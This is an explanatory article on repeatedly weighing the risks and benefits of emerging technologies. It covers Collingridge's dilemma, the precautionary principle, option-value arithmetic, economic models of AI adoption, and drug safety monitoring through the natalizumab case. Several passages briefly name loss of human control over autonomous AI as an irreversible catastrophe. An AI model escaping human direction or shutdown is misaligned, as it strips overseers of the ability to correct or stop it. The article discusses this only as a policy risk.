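# Continuous Risk-Benefit Assessment of Emerging Technologies such as AI and Biotechnology

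## What does it mean to weigh a technology's risks and benefits continuously?

Continuous risk-benefit assessment means repeatedly judging, over the life of a technology, whether its expected benefits justify its expected harms, and changing earlier decisions when the answer changes. In medicine, the most familiar case, a regulator approves a drug based on clinical trials, continues to monitor it, and can restrict or withdraw it if serious side effects appear in wider use. Governments have tried to assess hazardous biological research in a similar way, and companies and public bodies are now trying to do so for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time.

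AI and biotechnology often appear together in this literature because both are general tools, spread quickly, and can produce things that act or multiply by themselves, such as software agents and living organisms. Seifert, Iftekhar and Duforest (2023) write in *Existential threats beyond the bomb* that nuclear weapons still take vast industrial capabilities to build, whereas advances in AI and biotechnology may put similar destructive power within reach of small groups.

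### Basic terms

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence on general-purpose AI by over 100 experts, defines a hazard as any event or activity that could cause harm, and risk as the combination of a harm's probability and severity. Storing chlorine is a hazard anywhere, but the risk depends on how likely the tank is to leak and how many people live downwind. The simplest way to combine probability and severity is to multiply them. For example, a yearly chance of 1 in 1,000 of an accident that would kill 500 people gives an expected toll of half a death a year. Likewise, a technology's expected benefit depends on how much good it would do if it worked and how likely it is to work.

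Neither figure means much without a counterfactual, which is what would happen without the technology. Nuclear power shows how far the choice of comparison can move the verdict. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the *UCLA Law Review*, puts the toll of the 1986 Chernobyl disaster at roughly 35 deaths soon afterwards and about 4,000 projected deaths from cancer. By the same article's figures, coal-fired power stations in the United States alone caused 13,200 deaths from respiratory illness in 2010. Someone who compares a nuclear plant with no plant at all sees only the added danger, while someone who compares it with a coal plant may conclude that it saves lives. (The comparison counts deaths only, and leaves out costs such as evacuation and abandoned land.)

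Absolute and marginal risk also differ in their baseline. Absolute risk is all the risk a system poses after safeguards, whatever other systems exist. Marginal risk is the risk it adds to what other available systems and tools already pose. Suppose a company releases an AI model that could help someone make a poison, and a year later a rival releases an equally capable one. The second model has the same absolute risk as the first but adds little marginal risk, because a would-be poisoner could already use the first. Developers who consider only marginal risk can find every release acceptable while the total danger stays high, whereas considering only absolute risk may lead them to hold back a useful product without making anyone much safer.

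Continuous assessment means reassessing a technology's risks and benefits on a schedule or when new evidence arrives, with the power to change the earlier decision. In a one-off assessment, such as the review for a building permit, the decision is made once and then stands. Reassessment without the power to change the decision is only monitoring, as when an agency publishes yearly injury statistics for a product and nobody has to act on them.

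### The four parts of a continuous scheme

Any continuous scheme needs indicators to watch, a rule for weighing them, a schedule or trigger for review, and someone with the power to change the decision. A scheme for inspecting a road bridge has all four. Engineers measure cracks, rust and the weight of traffic, which are the indicators. Their rule is a limit on crack width, beyond which the danger of letting lorries across outweighs the convenience. They inspect the bridge every year, and also after a flood or a collision. The highway authority can then impose a weight limit or close the bridge. The crack limit is a threshold, which is a level of capability or risk, fixed in advance, at which a stated action is due.

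The scheme fails if any part is missing. Without a rule for how wide a crack can get, engineers will argue about it every year, often with the people who would lose most from a closure. If they inspect only once a year, flood damage can go unnoticed for eleven months. And if nobody has the power to close the bridge, it can still collapse after inspectors have recorded the damage.

Bridges are an easy case, though. They mostly decay slowly, in ways engineers have long studied, and a closed bridge stays closed. New technologies are harder to reassess, partly because the indicators themselves can go out of date. Bengio and colleagues describe AI rules that apply once a developer has used a certain amount of computing power to train a model. They note that developers can now make a model more capable by using more computing power when it runs, which a training threshold doesn't count. Some decisions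 also cannot be reversed. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work, nobody can retrieve all the copies. The gravest harms would leave people unable to act on any later assessment. One such harm is loss of control. According to the UN-appointed Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), this means that humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system.

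### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of science and technology, gave the classic account of why societies struggle to steer new technologies in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early on, people can change a technology easily, but they cannot foresee its harmful effects well enough to justify doing so. Once the effects are plain, "control has become costly and slow", as Genus and Stirling quote the book in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (2018).

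*Social Control of Technological Risks* explains both halves of the dilemma. Many effects of a technology appear only when people build it into products, use it at scale and adjust their behaviour to it, so much of the relevant information does not exist at the start. The same process later makes the technology harder to control, because firms, workers and customers come to depend on it and defend it. For example, industrial countries began to clean up cars only after putting millions of polluting ones on the road.

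The article describes the problem as a tension between knowledge and control. Knowledge means understanding the risks, their causes and the likely effect of any remedy. Control means having the technical skill, administrative capacity, legal authority and political support to apply the remedy. The article concludes from some forty years of environmental and safety regulation that the tension is real but less disabling than Collingridge's starkest wording suggests. Many new technologies cause harm through familiar mechanisms. For example, a new factory process may emit a pollutant whose behaviour chemists already understand, and regulators can act on that without understanding the process. In nuclear power and civil aviation, knowledge of rare accidents is poor but control is good, because technically competent organisations run the systems and can build in several layers of protection.

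This record is less reassuring for AI than it might seem. The article concedes that letting regulation lag and then catch up counts as success only if nothing collapses or becomes irreversible in the meantime. A decision or harm is irreversible if nobody can undo it, or can do so only at very high cost. The article also places technologies with diffuse, expansive and weakly defined capabilities among the hardest to manage, and general-purpose AI fits that description closely.

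Collingridge thought control was still possible and proposed remedies, but Genus and Stirling complain that later writers cite his dilemma and neglect them. The remedies concern what to build as much as when to regulate. He advised decision-makers to search continually for errors and to prefer technologies that they can correct cheaply. He also advised them to keep several technical options open so that no single one becomes indispensable, and to favour many small units over a few very large ones that need specialised, expensive infrastructure. Frontier AI fits this last recommendation poorly. Bengio and colleagues report that developing a leading system costs hundreds of millions of dollars and that a small number of models underpin applications in healthcare, finance and education, so one fault can spread to all those applications.

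Another response is to study a technology more thoroughly at the start. The OECD's *Emerging technology governance* (2023) recommends working "upstream", while a technology is still taking shape. Central to its approach is technology assessment, the organised study of a technology's likely effects on society to inform public decisions. But *Social Control of Technological Risks* argues that formal assessments have rarely guided decisions about risk in advance, and have drifted towards easier questions or mere procedure. The two positions are compatible if early study has a modest aim, such as identifying what to measure later, since some things can be learned only once a technology is in use.

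### The evidence dilemma

Recent reports on AI restate Collingridge's problem as an "evidence dilemma", in which policymakers must either act early on weak evidence or wait for strong evidence and risk acting too late. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), policymakers will often have to weigh the benefits and risks of imminent advances without a large body of scientific evidence. In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues write that premature measures may prove useless or harmful and may become entrenched, while delay can leave society exposed to serious harm.

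In Collingridge's formulation, early intervention is easy, but people don't yet know enough about the technology's effects. The worry about entrenched measures adds that rules, like technologies, can gain defenders, including the officials who administer them and firms that have already paid to comply. Rules therefore need review as much as technologies do.

The problem is harder with AI because the technology spreads and improves so quickly. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) notes in its preliminary report that electricity took decades to reach most households and the World Wide Web took about 15 years to reach a billion users, while ChatGPT reached 100 million in two months. The user thresholds differ, but the panel also reports that over a billion people now use conversational AI every week, less than four years after ChatGPT's launch. Bengio and colleagues observe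 that the best systems improve significantly from month to month, whereas major legislation typically takes years to draft, negotiate and implement. If a technology stays easy to change for only a year or two, a review every five years could miss that period.

The dilemma does not by itself favour action or delay, since opponents of regulation can point to the weak evidence and supporters to the danger of being late. The choice depends largely on which mistake people could correct. If officials restrict a product for a year and then find it safe, the public loses a year of its benefits, but a dangerous model may be impossible to withdraw once its developer has published it. The choice also depends on whether waiting would produce better evidence. According to Bengio and colleagues, AI developers hold much information that outsiders lack, and tests before release do not reliably predict how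 a system will behave in the world. Waiting will fill these gaps only if someone collects and discloses the data.

### The precautionary principle

The precautionary principle in environmental law is an older answer to the question of how to act on incomplete evidence. In the version governments adopted in the 1992 Rio Declaration, a threat of serious or irreversible damage can justify cost-effective preventive measures even without full scientific certainty. The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) explains how the Commission meant to apply the principle to the environment and to human, animal and plant health.

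The Commission rejected the view that precaution means seeking zero risk. Officials must first identify a potentially dangerous effect and have scientists evaluate it as fully as they can. If the risk is still too uncertain, the precautionary principle applies. Any measure must be in proportion to the chosen level of protection, and officials must examine the benefits and costs of both acting and not acting. They can also consider what the public will accept, and protecting health carries more weight than economic considerations. Responses can range from funding research or warning the public to a total ban, and deciding to do nothing may also be legitimate. The Commission called choosing an acceptable level of risk a political responsibility and said scientific advice can inform that choice but not settle it.

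Precautionary measures are provisional, but they may have no fixed end date because their duration depends on the progress of science. They remain in force while the data are inadequate and the risk seems too high to impose on society, and research must continue in the meantime so that officials can re-examine them. The Commission drew here on a World Trade Organization agreement covering food safety and animal and plant health, which requires a country that restricts a product on insufficient evidence to seek the missing information and review the restriction within a reasonable time. The Commission added that tight budgets or political priorities should not excuse long delays. Even so, the lack of a fixed date is a weakness in a continuous scheme, because a provisional measure could last indefinitely if nobody does the research.

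It therefore matters a great deal who must produce the evidence. For drugs, pesticides and food additives, European law treats a product as hazardous until the company shows otherwise. Where no approval procedure exists, users, consumer associations or public authorities may have to demonstrate the danger. The Commission was willing to shift this burden to producers case by case, but declined to make that a general rule.

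The opposite default is to permit a technology until someone shows that it does harm. People then get the benefits sooner, society loses fewer good products to unfounded fears, and real use yields information that no laboratory study could. But the evidence of harm may come from people being injured, and they may have to prove the cause even though they often know least about the product. Either default can be part of a continuous scheme, since an authority can withdraw a permission or lift a restriction. But permitting first is safe only if the authority can still withdraw the technology and limit the damage once the harm becomes visible.

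A dispute over British beef shows how the choice of default can matter. The European Commission had banned beef exports from the United Kingdom to reduce the spread of BSE, or "mad cow disease". In 1998 the European Court of Justice held that when the existence or extent of a risk to human health is uncertain, European institutions may protect people before the seriousness of the risk is fully apparent. Under the permissive default, exports would have continued until someone proved that the meat caused disease in humans, even though the human form of BSE can take years to produce symptoms.

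## Why assess repeatedly instead of deciding once?

When people cannot undo a decision but expect to know more later, keeping the decision open has a value of its own. Arrow and Fisher showed this for the development of natural land in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), and Claude Henry published a similar result that year. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis leaves this value out because it assumes that people must decide now and keep to their decision.

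The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in its manual on cost-benefit analysis and the environment, illustrates the argument with a forest that its owner could clear for farmland. The value of the crops is fairly predictable, but the forest's value is unknown because it may contain very valuable genetic material. If the owner clears the forest now, any such material is lost, but if they keep it, they can still clear it next year. A standard analysis compares clearing the forest now with preserving it forever, and ignores the possibility of waiting to learn more. Option value is the extra worth of a choice that lets people act on what they learn later. (Environmental economists usually call it "quasi-option value", because "option value" has another meaning in their field.) It exists only when there is uncertainty, an irreversible choice and a real prospect of learning more.

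Henry's result also implies that someone who expects better information before a later choice should take a less irreversible position today, which economists call the irreversibility effect. In *Experimental Evidence on the Irreversibility Effect*, Rauchs and Willinger (1996) found strong support for it in the choices of experimental subjects. The original proofs covered all-or-nothing choices and benefits that rise in proportion to scale, and later theorists doubted that the effect held much more widely. In *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002) argue that it does hold more widely, with two exceptions that they consider special cases of little practical importance.

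### A two-period example

Suppose that a new technology yields a benefit of 10 in its first period of use. In the second period it yields either a further 30, with probability 0.9, or a loss of 200, with probability 0.1. Between the two periods, people learn which it will be. The possible policies have these expected values:

- Adopting now with no way back is worth 10 + (0.9 × 30) − (0.1 × 200) = 10 + 27 − 20 = 17.
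- Waiting for the answer, and adopting only if it is good, is worth 0.9 × 30 = 27.
- Adopting now, and withdrawing the technology if the answer is bad, is worth 10 + 27 = 37.

A one-off analysis would favor irreversible adoption because its expected value is positive, at 17, but waiting is worth 10 more. A positive expected value is therefore not enough to decide whether to adopt now. With the same odds and payoffs, people should start at once if they can withdraw the technology later, and wait if they cannot.

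The information is worth 20 here. Without it, people who waited would go ahead in the second period anyway, for an expected 27 − 20 = 7, whereas with it they get 27. But waiting also means giving up the first period's benefit of 10. In *Quasi-Option Value*, Fisher and Hanemann (1985) distinguished the value of the information from the net gain from waiting, in reply to a critic who they thought had confused the two. Option value in their sense is positive, but waiting can still be the wrong choice. If the technology yielded 25 in the first period instead of 10, irreversible adoption would be worth 25 + 7 = 32, more than the 27 from waiting, although the information would still be worth 20.

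Few decisions are either fully reversible or fully irreversible. Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, complains that irreversibility is poorly defined, since time runs one way and any loss is in a sense irreversible. For a choice like this one, though, a rough probability that the technology could be withdrawn is enough. If attempts to withdraw it would fail half the time, early adoption would be worth 10 + 27 − 10 = 27, the same as waiting. People should adopt now if withdrawal is more likely to succeed than that, and wait if it is less likely.

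The practical importance of option value is less clear. The OECD chapter describes only a handful of estimates. In one, Bulte and colleagues found that uncertainty about the value of Costa Rican forests justified more conservation, but ordinary valuation questions, such as how to count benefits to other countries, mattered much more.

### When people learn only by using the technology

The discussion so far has assumed that we learn the truth whether or not anyone uses the technology. Fisher and Hanemann call this independent learning, and give the example of biologists who study the medicinal properties of wild plants without clearing the land. With dependent learning, only development produces the information. An oil company, for instance, may have to drill exploratory wells to find out whether an offshore field is worth exploiting.

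If people can learn a technology's true effects only by using it, they learn nothing by waiting. They face the same odds in the second period, and adopting then is worth 27 − 20 = 7. Adopting immediately is worth 17 even if nobody can reverse it, so waiting only loses the first period's benefit.

A small trial can be worth more than either option. Suppose that people adopt the technology at 5% of full scale, that they cannot reverse this adoption, and that the trial shows whether the technology is beneficial or harmful. The trial yields 0.5 in the first period. If the technology is beneficial, they expand to full scale and gain 30. If it is harmful, they lose 10, which is 5% of the full-scale loss. Weighted by their probabilities, these outcomes contribute 27 and −1, so the trial is worth 0.5 + 27 − 1 = 26.5.

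| Policy | Expected value if the truth emerges anyway | Expected value if only use reveals it |
|---|---|---|
| Adopt fully, no withdrawal | 17 | 17 |
| Adopt fully, withdrawal possible | 37 | 37 |
| Wait one period | 27 | 7 |
| Irreversible 5% trial that reveals the truth | 26.5 | 26.5 |

This is the basic argument for small, reversible trials. Project Syndicate's *The Right Way to Regulate AI* applies it to AI, recommending more small-scale experiments instead of a pause in development.

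The argument depends heavily on how much people learn from a small trial. *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) assumes that the chance of detecting a harm equals the share of full adoption. On that assumption, a 5% trial would usually miss the harm, people would then expand adoption anyway, and the irreversible trial would be worth only about 8.5. The best irreversible first step would be 75% of full scale, worth about 18. Small trials are therefore attractive only if they reveal far more than their size suggests. They may if researchers look hard for harm and compare users with similar people who do not use the technology.

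A trial is itself dangerous when making it smaller does not reduce the possible harm. An organism that reproduces can spread from a single field, and people can copy a published AI model without limit. If a 5% trial carried the full risk of losing 200, it would be worth 0.5 + 27 − 20 = 7.5, barely more than waiting without learning anything. If the possible loss were 400, the trial would be worth −12.5, and people would do better never to use the technology unless they could study it safely first. Charlier's *Effet irréversibilité et information endogène* analyses the release of genetically modified organisms as a case in which only an irreversible commitment brings new information. The irreversibility effect, which is the usual economic reason for holding back, can then disappear even though the danger remains. Containment and laboratory work are valuable partly because they can let people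 learn about a technology without releasing it.

### Acemoglu and Lensman's model

The two-period example contains a single review. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) model a case in which knowledge improves continuously and the best decision changes with it. Their economy has many sectors, each of which can use an old technology or a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have many harmful uses, which they call a "disaster".

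If a disaster happens, every sector using the new technology suffers continuing damage. The damage is proportional to the technology's capability, on the reasoning that people can do more harm with a more capable tool. Some sectors can escape the damage by switching back to the old technology, but others cannot. Society learns by waiting, since each year without a disaster makes it less likely that one will ever come. This learning does not depend on how many sectors have adopted the technology.

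If the new technology suits all sectors equally well, society should adopt it in a given sector when

N − O > μλη × [O/(ρ − g) + (δ − 1)N/(ρ − G)]

The left side is the immediate gain, the output N from the new technology minus the output O from the old one. The right side is the expected loss from getting stuck. The yearly chance of a disaster is μλ, where μ is the probability currently assigned to a disaster ever happening and λ is its yearly arrival rate if it will. The probability that the sector cannot switch back is η. The bracket adds the value of the old output that the sector would lose to the damage in excess of the new output. Damage as a multiple of the new output is δ, the growth rates of the old and new technologies are g and G, and the rate at which society discounts the future is ρ.

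Adoption is gradual under this rule, starting in sectors where little can go wrong. More dangerous sectors follow as years without a disaster lower μ and the new technology pulls ahead of the old one. Adoption typically starts slowly and then accelerates. For illustration, Acemoglu and Lensman set the initial probability of disaster at 20%, the average wait for a disaster at 20 years if one is coming, and the chance of getting stuck at one half. After 20 years without a disaster, the probability falls to about 8%, and after 40 years to about 3%. If the new technology grows at 2.6% a year and the old one at 2%, full adoption should take about 40 years.

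With growth of 3.8%, full adoption should take almost 60 years. Faster growth justifies slower adoption here because the potential damage grows along with the benefits. Rapid growth also gives the distant future more weight, so a few years' delay matters little compared with permanent damage. The term 1/(ρ − G), where ρ is the discount rate and G is the growth rate, measures this effect. With Acemoglu and Lensman's discount rate of 4%, it multiplies the current year's excess damage by about 71 when growth is 2.6% and by 500 when growth is 3.8%. Much of the difference between the two paths thus comes from choosing a growth rate so close to the discount rate. The result also depends on damages being large. In sectors where the damage would be smaller than the technology's output, faster growth justifies more adoption.

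Private firms adopt too early in this model because they bear only part of the damage. They may also adopt in the wrong order. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of AI-generated disinformation, which could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for social media platforms. A tax tailored to each sector could correct both problems, but a regulator would need detailed knowledge to set it. A uniform tax slows adoption without changing the order. Acemoglu and Lensman therefore also consider a "regulatory sandbox", in which firms in low-harm sectors can adopt freely while those in high-harm sectors must wait until a set date.

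### Objections to the model

Gans makes the main objection to Acemoglu and Lensman's case for delay, that people may discover the harms of AI only by using it. In Gans's two-period model, learning by use favours faster adoption if people can reverse it. If they cannot, a planner already inclined to adopt should hold back somewhat to limit the damage if the technology proves harmful, but one inclined to refuse may do better to adopt a little in order to learn. The case for delay holds again when people can learn in a laboratory and adoption is irreversible.

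Acemoglu and Lensman defend their assumption by arguing that people can gradually recognise many misuses without widespread adoption. Gans replies, in effect, that laboratories can find direct effects but miss the ways people adapt. For example, generative AI might demotivate students by making assessment harder, yet give them better personal tuition in the longer run. Both points seem right, but for different harms. Testers can ask an unreleased model for help with a poison, but they cannot observe in a laboratory what ten years of AI tutoring does to a school system. Adopting all uses of AI at the same speed would therefore be a mistake.

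The model makes other important simplifications, several of which Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge. Early adoption might itself increase the risk, and regulation might prevent misuse, which would justify faster adoption. They also assume that society is indifferent to risk, which economists who weigh growth against extinction have questioned. Nobody knows the right values for the main parameters, so the 40- and 60-year paths are illustrations, not forecasts. The Competitive Enterprise Institute, an American free-market advocacy group, has a broader objection. Its *AI Economics Must Avoid The Ethical Mistakes Of Climate Economics* cites the paper and warns that academic research can become a tool to advance a preset policy agenda.

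Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, combine learning by use with learning by waiting. In their model, a firm can expand a technology but never shrink it, may know more than the regulator, and is more willing than society to take risks. They show that the regulator can get the best guaranteed result by capping how far the firm may expand in each period and revising the cap as evidence arrives. The firm can still choose to go slower, and if a firm with a taste for risk does so, it probably has a good reason, and society gains from its caution. In their earlier *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), they recommend a fixed tax on risky research together with a hard quota on experimentation, which they compare to existing regulatory sandboxes.

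### When repeated assessment fails

Reassessment can prevent a harm only if some sign of it arrives first. If the loss of 200 in the two-period example were the first sign of trouble, the right to withdraw would be worthless, and early adoption would be worth 17 instead of 37. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, withdrawing still helps after a disaster begins, because the damage accumulates over time and sectors that switch back avoid further damage.

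When harms can occur suddenly, a record without incidents is also weak evidence of safety, especially if the technology keeps changing. Writing in June 2026, Koh and Sanguanmoo judge that a 2023 open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems now looks premature, reasoning that more powerful systems had not caused significant harm and that building them had taught people a great deal. That evidence is relevant, but it does not show that going ahead was a good bet. In the two-period example, nine out of ten irreversible adopters would succeed, even though waiting for the information had the higher expected value when they chose.

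Dependence on a technology develops more slowly, and a government may keep the legal right to withdraw the technology long after withdrawal has become impractical. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest that schools may be unable to give up language models even if it becomes clear that they harm learning. This affects how early reviews should come. Suppose that withdrawal would fail with probability 0.2 if reviewers acted after one year, and 0.8 if they acted after five. With the other figures in the two-period example unchanged, early adoption would be worth 33 with the early review and 21 with the late one. Waiting is worth 27, so early adoption would be better than waiting only with the early review.

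Delay can also cause irreversible harm. If a new treatment would save lives, people who die during an extra year of study do not benefit from a better decision later. The OECD chapter makes a similar point about climate policy, where acting early may waste money that can't be recovered, but waiting allows irreversible warming. In such cases, both acting early and waiting have option value.

Waiting does not necessarily stop the danger either. The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, distinguishes the risk of building a more capable AI system from the risk of keeping an existing one in use. A pause removes the first risk while it lasts, but the risk from existing systems continues, and at 1% a month it adds up to about 11% over a year. The catastrophe in the model is an irreversible loss of human control, so no later review could correct it.

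In this model, a pause is therefore worthwhile only if safety research reduces the danger quickly enough. In a scenario based on the judgements of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, full-speed development carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. Devoting all computing power to safety research before resuming development can reduce this to 8%. Customers would lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services, including all the value from the first two years. These figures assume a minimum rate of progress in safety research, which nobody has measured.

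Finally, reviewers may lack the power to reverse a decision. In the two-period example, irreversible adoption is worth 17 however much people learn afterwards, so a review that cannot change the decision uses resources without improving the outcome. Formal power may not be enough either, because a regulator can lose the will to use it. Koh and Sanguanmoo describe several ways this can happen. A firm may change its behaviour to influence future rules. Evidence may rule out some of the dangers that originally justified a policy. Or the technology may grow to a point where enforcing the policy no longer seems worthwhile. They prove that, in their model, among the policies that offer the best guarantee, only an adjustable speed limit always gives the regulator reason to keep it. They leave open where to set the limit, who should decide, and how to enforce it.

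## How does medicine keep benefit and risk under review?

Medicines regulators have long had to decide how much risk to accept, who should judge it and how to enforce their decisions. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does this. In the European Union, the European Medicines Agency (EMA) assesses medicines and the European Commission makes the binding decisions.

### The decision to approve

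A company first tests a new drug on small groups of people, mainly to find a tolerable dose. It then runs larger trials that usually assign patients at random to the new drug or to a placebo or existing treatment. The comparison group shows what would likely have happened without the new drug. The FDA approves the drug only if there is substantial evidence that it works. Since every drug can do harm, the agency counts a drug as safe if its benefits outweigh its risks.

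FDA reviewers set out this comparison in a standard framework, described in the FDA's *Benefit-Risk Assessment for New Drug and Biological Products* (2023). They analyse the condition, the treatments patients already have, the drug's benefit, and its risks and how they could be managed. For each of these, they record the evidence and uncertainties in one column and their conclusions and reasons in another, and then reach an overall judgement. A risk of liver failure might be acceptable in a drug for an otherwise untreatable cancer, but not in a hay fever tablet when patients already have others. The FDA also tolerates less risk in preventive medicines, because the people who take them may be healthy.

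The framework has no formula for weighing benefit against risk, so the agency has to use judgment. Companies can submit numerical analyses of the trade-off, which the agency considers but does not treat as decisive. It judges a drug for the whole group of intended patients, so it may refuse one that some well-informed patients would gladly take. It can also count harm to people who were never meant to take the drug. With opioid painkillers, for example, it considers misuse and accidental exposure among anyone who might get hold of them.

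### Reports and reviews after approval

Regulators always approve drugs on incomplete evidence. EMA's *ICH guideline E2C (R2) on periodic benefit-risk evaluation report (PBRER)* (2013) notes that trials involve limited numbers of patients, often exclude people at higher risk or on other drugs, and provide little long-term data. Rare harms are especially easy to miss. If a drug causes a fatal reaction in 1 patient in 1,000, there is about a one-in-three chance that no case will occur in a trial that gives it to 1,100 people (0.999^1,100 ≈ 0.33).

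Regulators keep collecting evidence once a drug is in ordinary use. Doctors and patients report suspected side effects, companies pass on the reports they receive, and researchers analyse health records. Several similar reports may amount to a "signal", meaning information that suggests a new causal link and is convincing enough to justify further checks. Reports alone cannot show how common a side effect is, because many cases go unreported and regulators may not know how many people took the drug.

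Companies must also review the overall balance of benefit and risk at regular intervals. The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), which brings together regulators and the drug industry, sets the format for these reports in its guideline E2C(R2). Earlier reports concentrated on safety, but the current version, the periodic benefit-risk evaluation report, adds a formal evaluation of benefit, on the reasoning that a new risk is hard to interpret without one.

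The report has 19 numbered sections and appendices. The company describes where the drug is on sale, how many people have taken it, any safety measures taken since the last report, and what new studies have found. It evaluates each signal and important risk, and whether earlier precautions worked. It then evaluates the benefit, taking into account outside changes such as bacteria becoming resistant to an antibiotic. Finally, it weighs benefit against risk separately for each approved use, explains its reasoning and proposes any action needed. The analysis leaves out cost-effectiveness, and can be brief if little has changed.

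For new drugs, many regions require a safety report every six months for at least the first two years. In the standard European cycle, reports are then due yearly and later every three years, according to EMA's *Periodic safety update reports (PSURs)*. European authorities can set a different interval for any active substance and can demand a report at any time. A company has 70 days after its data cut-off to submit a report covering six or twelve months, and 90 days if the period is longer. It must report urgent safety findings immediately.

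The company that sells the drug writes these reports, so it matters who reviews them. In Europe, the reviewer is mainly EMA's Pharmacovigilance Risk Assessment Committee. Its members include an expert from each EU country and representatives of patients and health professionals. If a serious concern arises about a medicine authorised for the whole EU, the European Commission can ask the committee for a formal review. According to EMA's *Questions and answers* on these reviews, the committee can question the company and hold a public hearing. It can then recommend keeping the authorisation, changing its terms, adding conditions such as a new safety study, or suspending or revoking it.

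The committee cannot itself withdraw a medicine. Its recommendation goes to EMA's main committee on human medicines, which has 30 days to adopt an opinion and must give scientific grounds for any disagreement. The Commission then decides, although *Improving Risk Assessment in the European Food Safety Authority* describes it as mostly rubber-stamping EMA's opinions. If patients need protection before then, a member state can suspend use of the medicine on its own territory.

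### Natalizumab

Natalizumab (Tysabri) is an infusion for multiple sclerosis (MS), a disease in which the immune system damages the brain and spinal cord. The drug keeps immune cells out of the brain. *Uncertainty in Benefit and Risk*, a 2014 presentation by senior FDA official Robert Temple, reports that it reduced relapses by about 68% compared with placebo, a large effect for the time. The FDA approved natalizumab on 23 November 2004, when patients had few alternatives. It based the approval on one year of data and required the manufacturer, Biogen Idec, to produce two-year data. Only about 1,100 MS patients had taken the drug for a year or more, according to Jones and Katz in *Progressive Multifocal Leukoencephalopathy (PML) in Natalizumab-Treated Patients*.

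In February 2005 the FDA received reports of two patients with progressive multifocal leukoencephalopathy (PML), a rare and often fatal brain infection. The virus that causes it is common and usually harmless but can attack the brain when immunity is weak. Both patients had taken natalizumab for more than two years, along with interferon, another MS drug. Biogen suspended sales and clinical trials that month.

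Doctors had seen no cases in the trials before approval. Both patients were in follow-up studies that the FDA had required as a condition of approval (FDA, 2005). Without those studies, the connection might have taken much longer to find.

A third case, in a patient with Crohn's disease, brought the total to about 3 in 3,000 patients. The two-year data confirmed the benefit. The main uncertainty was whether the risk would keep rising with longer use, since few people had taken the drug for much more than two years. In March 2006 an FDA advisory committee heard from patients who knew that the infection could kill them and still wanted the drug back. The committee voted unanimously to allow its return to the market.

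The FDA allowed natalizumab sales to resume on 5 June 2006, but only for use without other immune-modifying drugs, in patients for whom other treatments had failed or proved intolerable (FDA, 2006). Patients, prescribers and infusion centres all had to enrol in the TOUCH programme. Staff complete a checklist before every infusion, and if an answer raises concern, they withhold the drug until the prescriber specifically authorises it. If a centre doesn't return the checklist, Biogen generally sends no more of the drug for that patient. The programme also counts everyone who receives natalizumab in the United States, so the FDA can calculate how often PML occurs among them.

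These restrictions did not eliminate the infection. Two new cases in 2008 occurred in people taking natalizumab alone, so interferon could not be the whole explanation. By January 2012 there were 201 cases among roughly 96,600 patients worldwide, or about 2 per 1,000. Follow-up had by then shown that the risk rose with longer treatment and with earlier use of drugs that suppress the immune system. That month the FDA cleared a blood test for antibodies to the virus. The FDA's *New risk factor for Progressive Multifocal Leukoencephalopathy (PML) associated with Tysabri (natalizumab)* (2012) gave these estimates for patients who tested positive:

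| Time on natalizumab | No earlier immunosuppressant | Earlier immunosuppressant |
|---|---|---|
| 1–24 months | Under 1 per 1,000 | 2 per 1,000 |
| 25–48 months | 4 per 1,000 | 11 per 1,000 |

Doctors now also use antibody levels to separate patients by risk. *Natalizumab-associated progressive multifocal leukoencephalopathy* (Glenn, Berger and McEntire, 2025) cites estimates of 1 in 10,000 for patients who test negative and 1 in 113 for those with high levels after two to four years of treatment. The overall figure in February 2024 was 3.43 per 1,000, which describes neither group well. A negative result can change, so doctors repeat the test about every six months. In one study, 10.9% of patients who began treatment without antibodies later tested positive.

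Natalizumab worked as well as before, but its benefit relative to the alternatives also changed. By 2014 patients could choose from several new oral treatments. Ocrelizumab, a more recent drug, has shown similar effects on relapses and disability with a far lower risk of PML. A patient with high antibody levels who could take either drug now has much less reason to choose natalizumab than in 2006. The case for natalizumab remains stronger for someone who tests negative.

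It is unclear how many infections these measures have prevented. Jones and Katz, who worked in the FDA's neurology division, ended their presentation on the TOUCH program by asking whether it really helps. *Natalizumab-treated patients at high risk for PML persistently excrete JC polyomavirus* reports only a modest fall in incidence in the nearly four years after antibody testing began. That figure is all cases to date divided by all patients to date, so it would fall slowly even if new patients were at much lower risk.

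### How well does the system work?

Natalizumab's link to PML was relatively easy to detect because PML is distinctive and very rare in people with MS, and the first patients were already in a study. For most drugs, regulators depend heavily on voluntary reports from doctors and patients. *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies and found a median under-reporting rate of 94%.

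Regulators and companies can also be slow to act on the reports they do get. Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson (2016) studied 462 medicines that companies or regulators withdrew between 1953 and 2013 because of side effects. The median delay between the first report of the side effect and the first withdrawal was six years, and it did not consistently shorten over the period. Some delay is reasonable, since one report may be a coincidence and a hasty withdrawal can deprive patients of a useful drug. The study also found that only 43 of the 462 medicines were withdrawn worldwide, which suggests that countries often reached different decisions about the same drug.

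Less drastic measures can also fail. EMA's *Meeting highlights from the Pharmacovigilance Risk Assessment Committee (PRAC) 7-10 June 2022* (2022) reported that the committee wanted the obesity drug amfepramone withdrawn because earlier restrictions had not worked well enough. The European Commission had ordered its withdrawal in 2000, but an EU court annulled that order two years later, ruling that the Commission lacked the legal power to make it.

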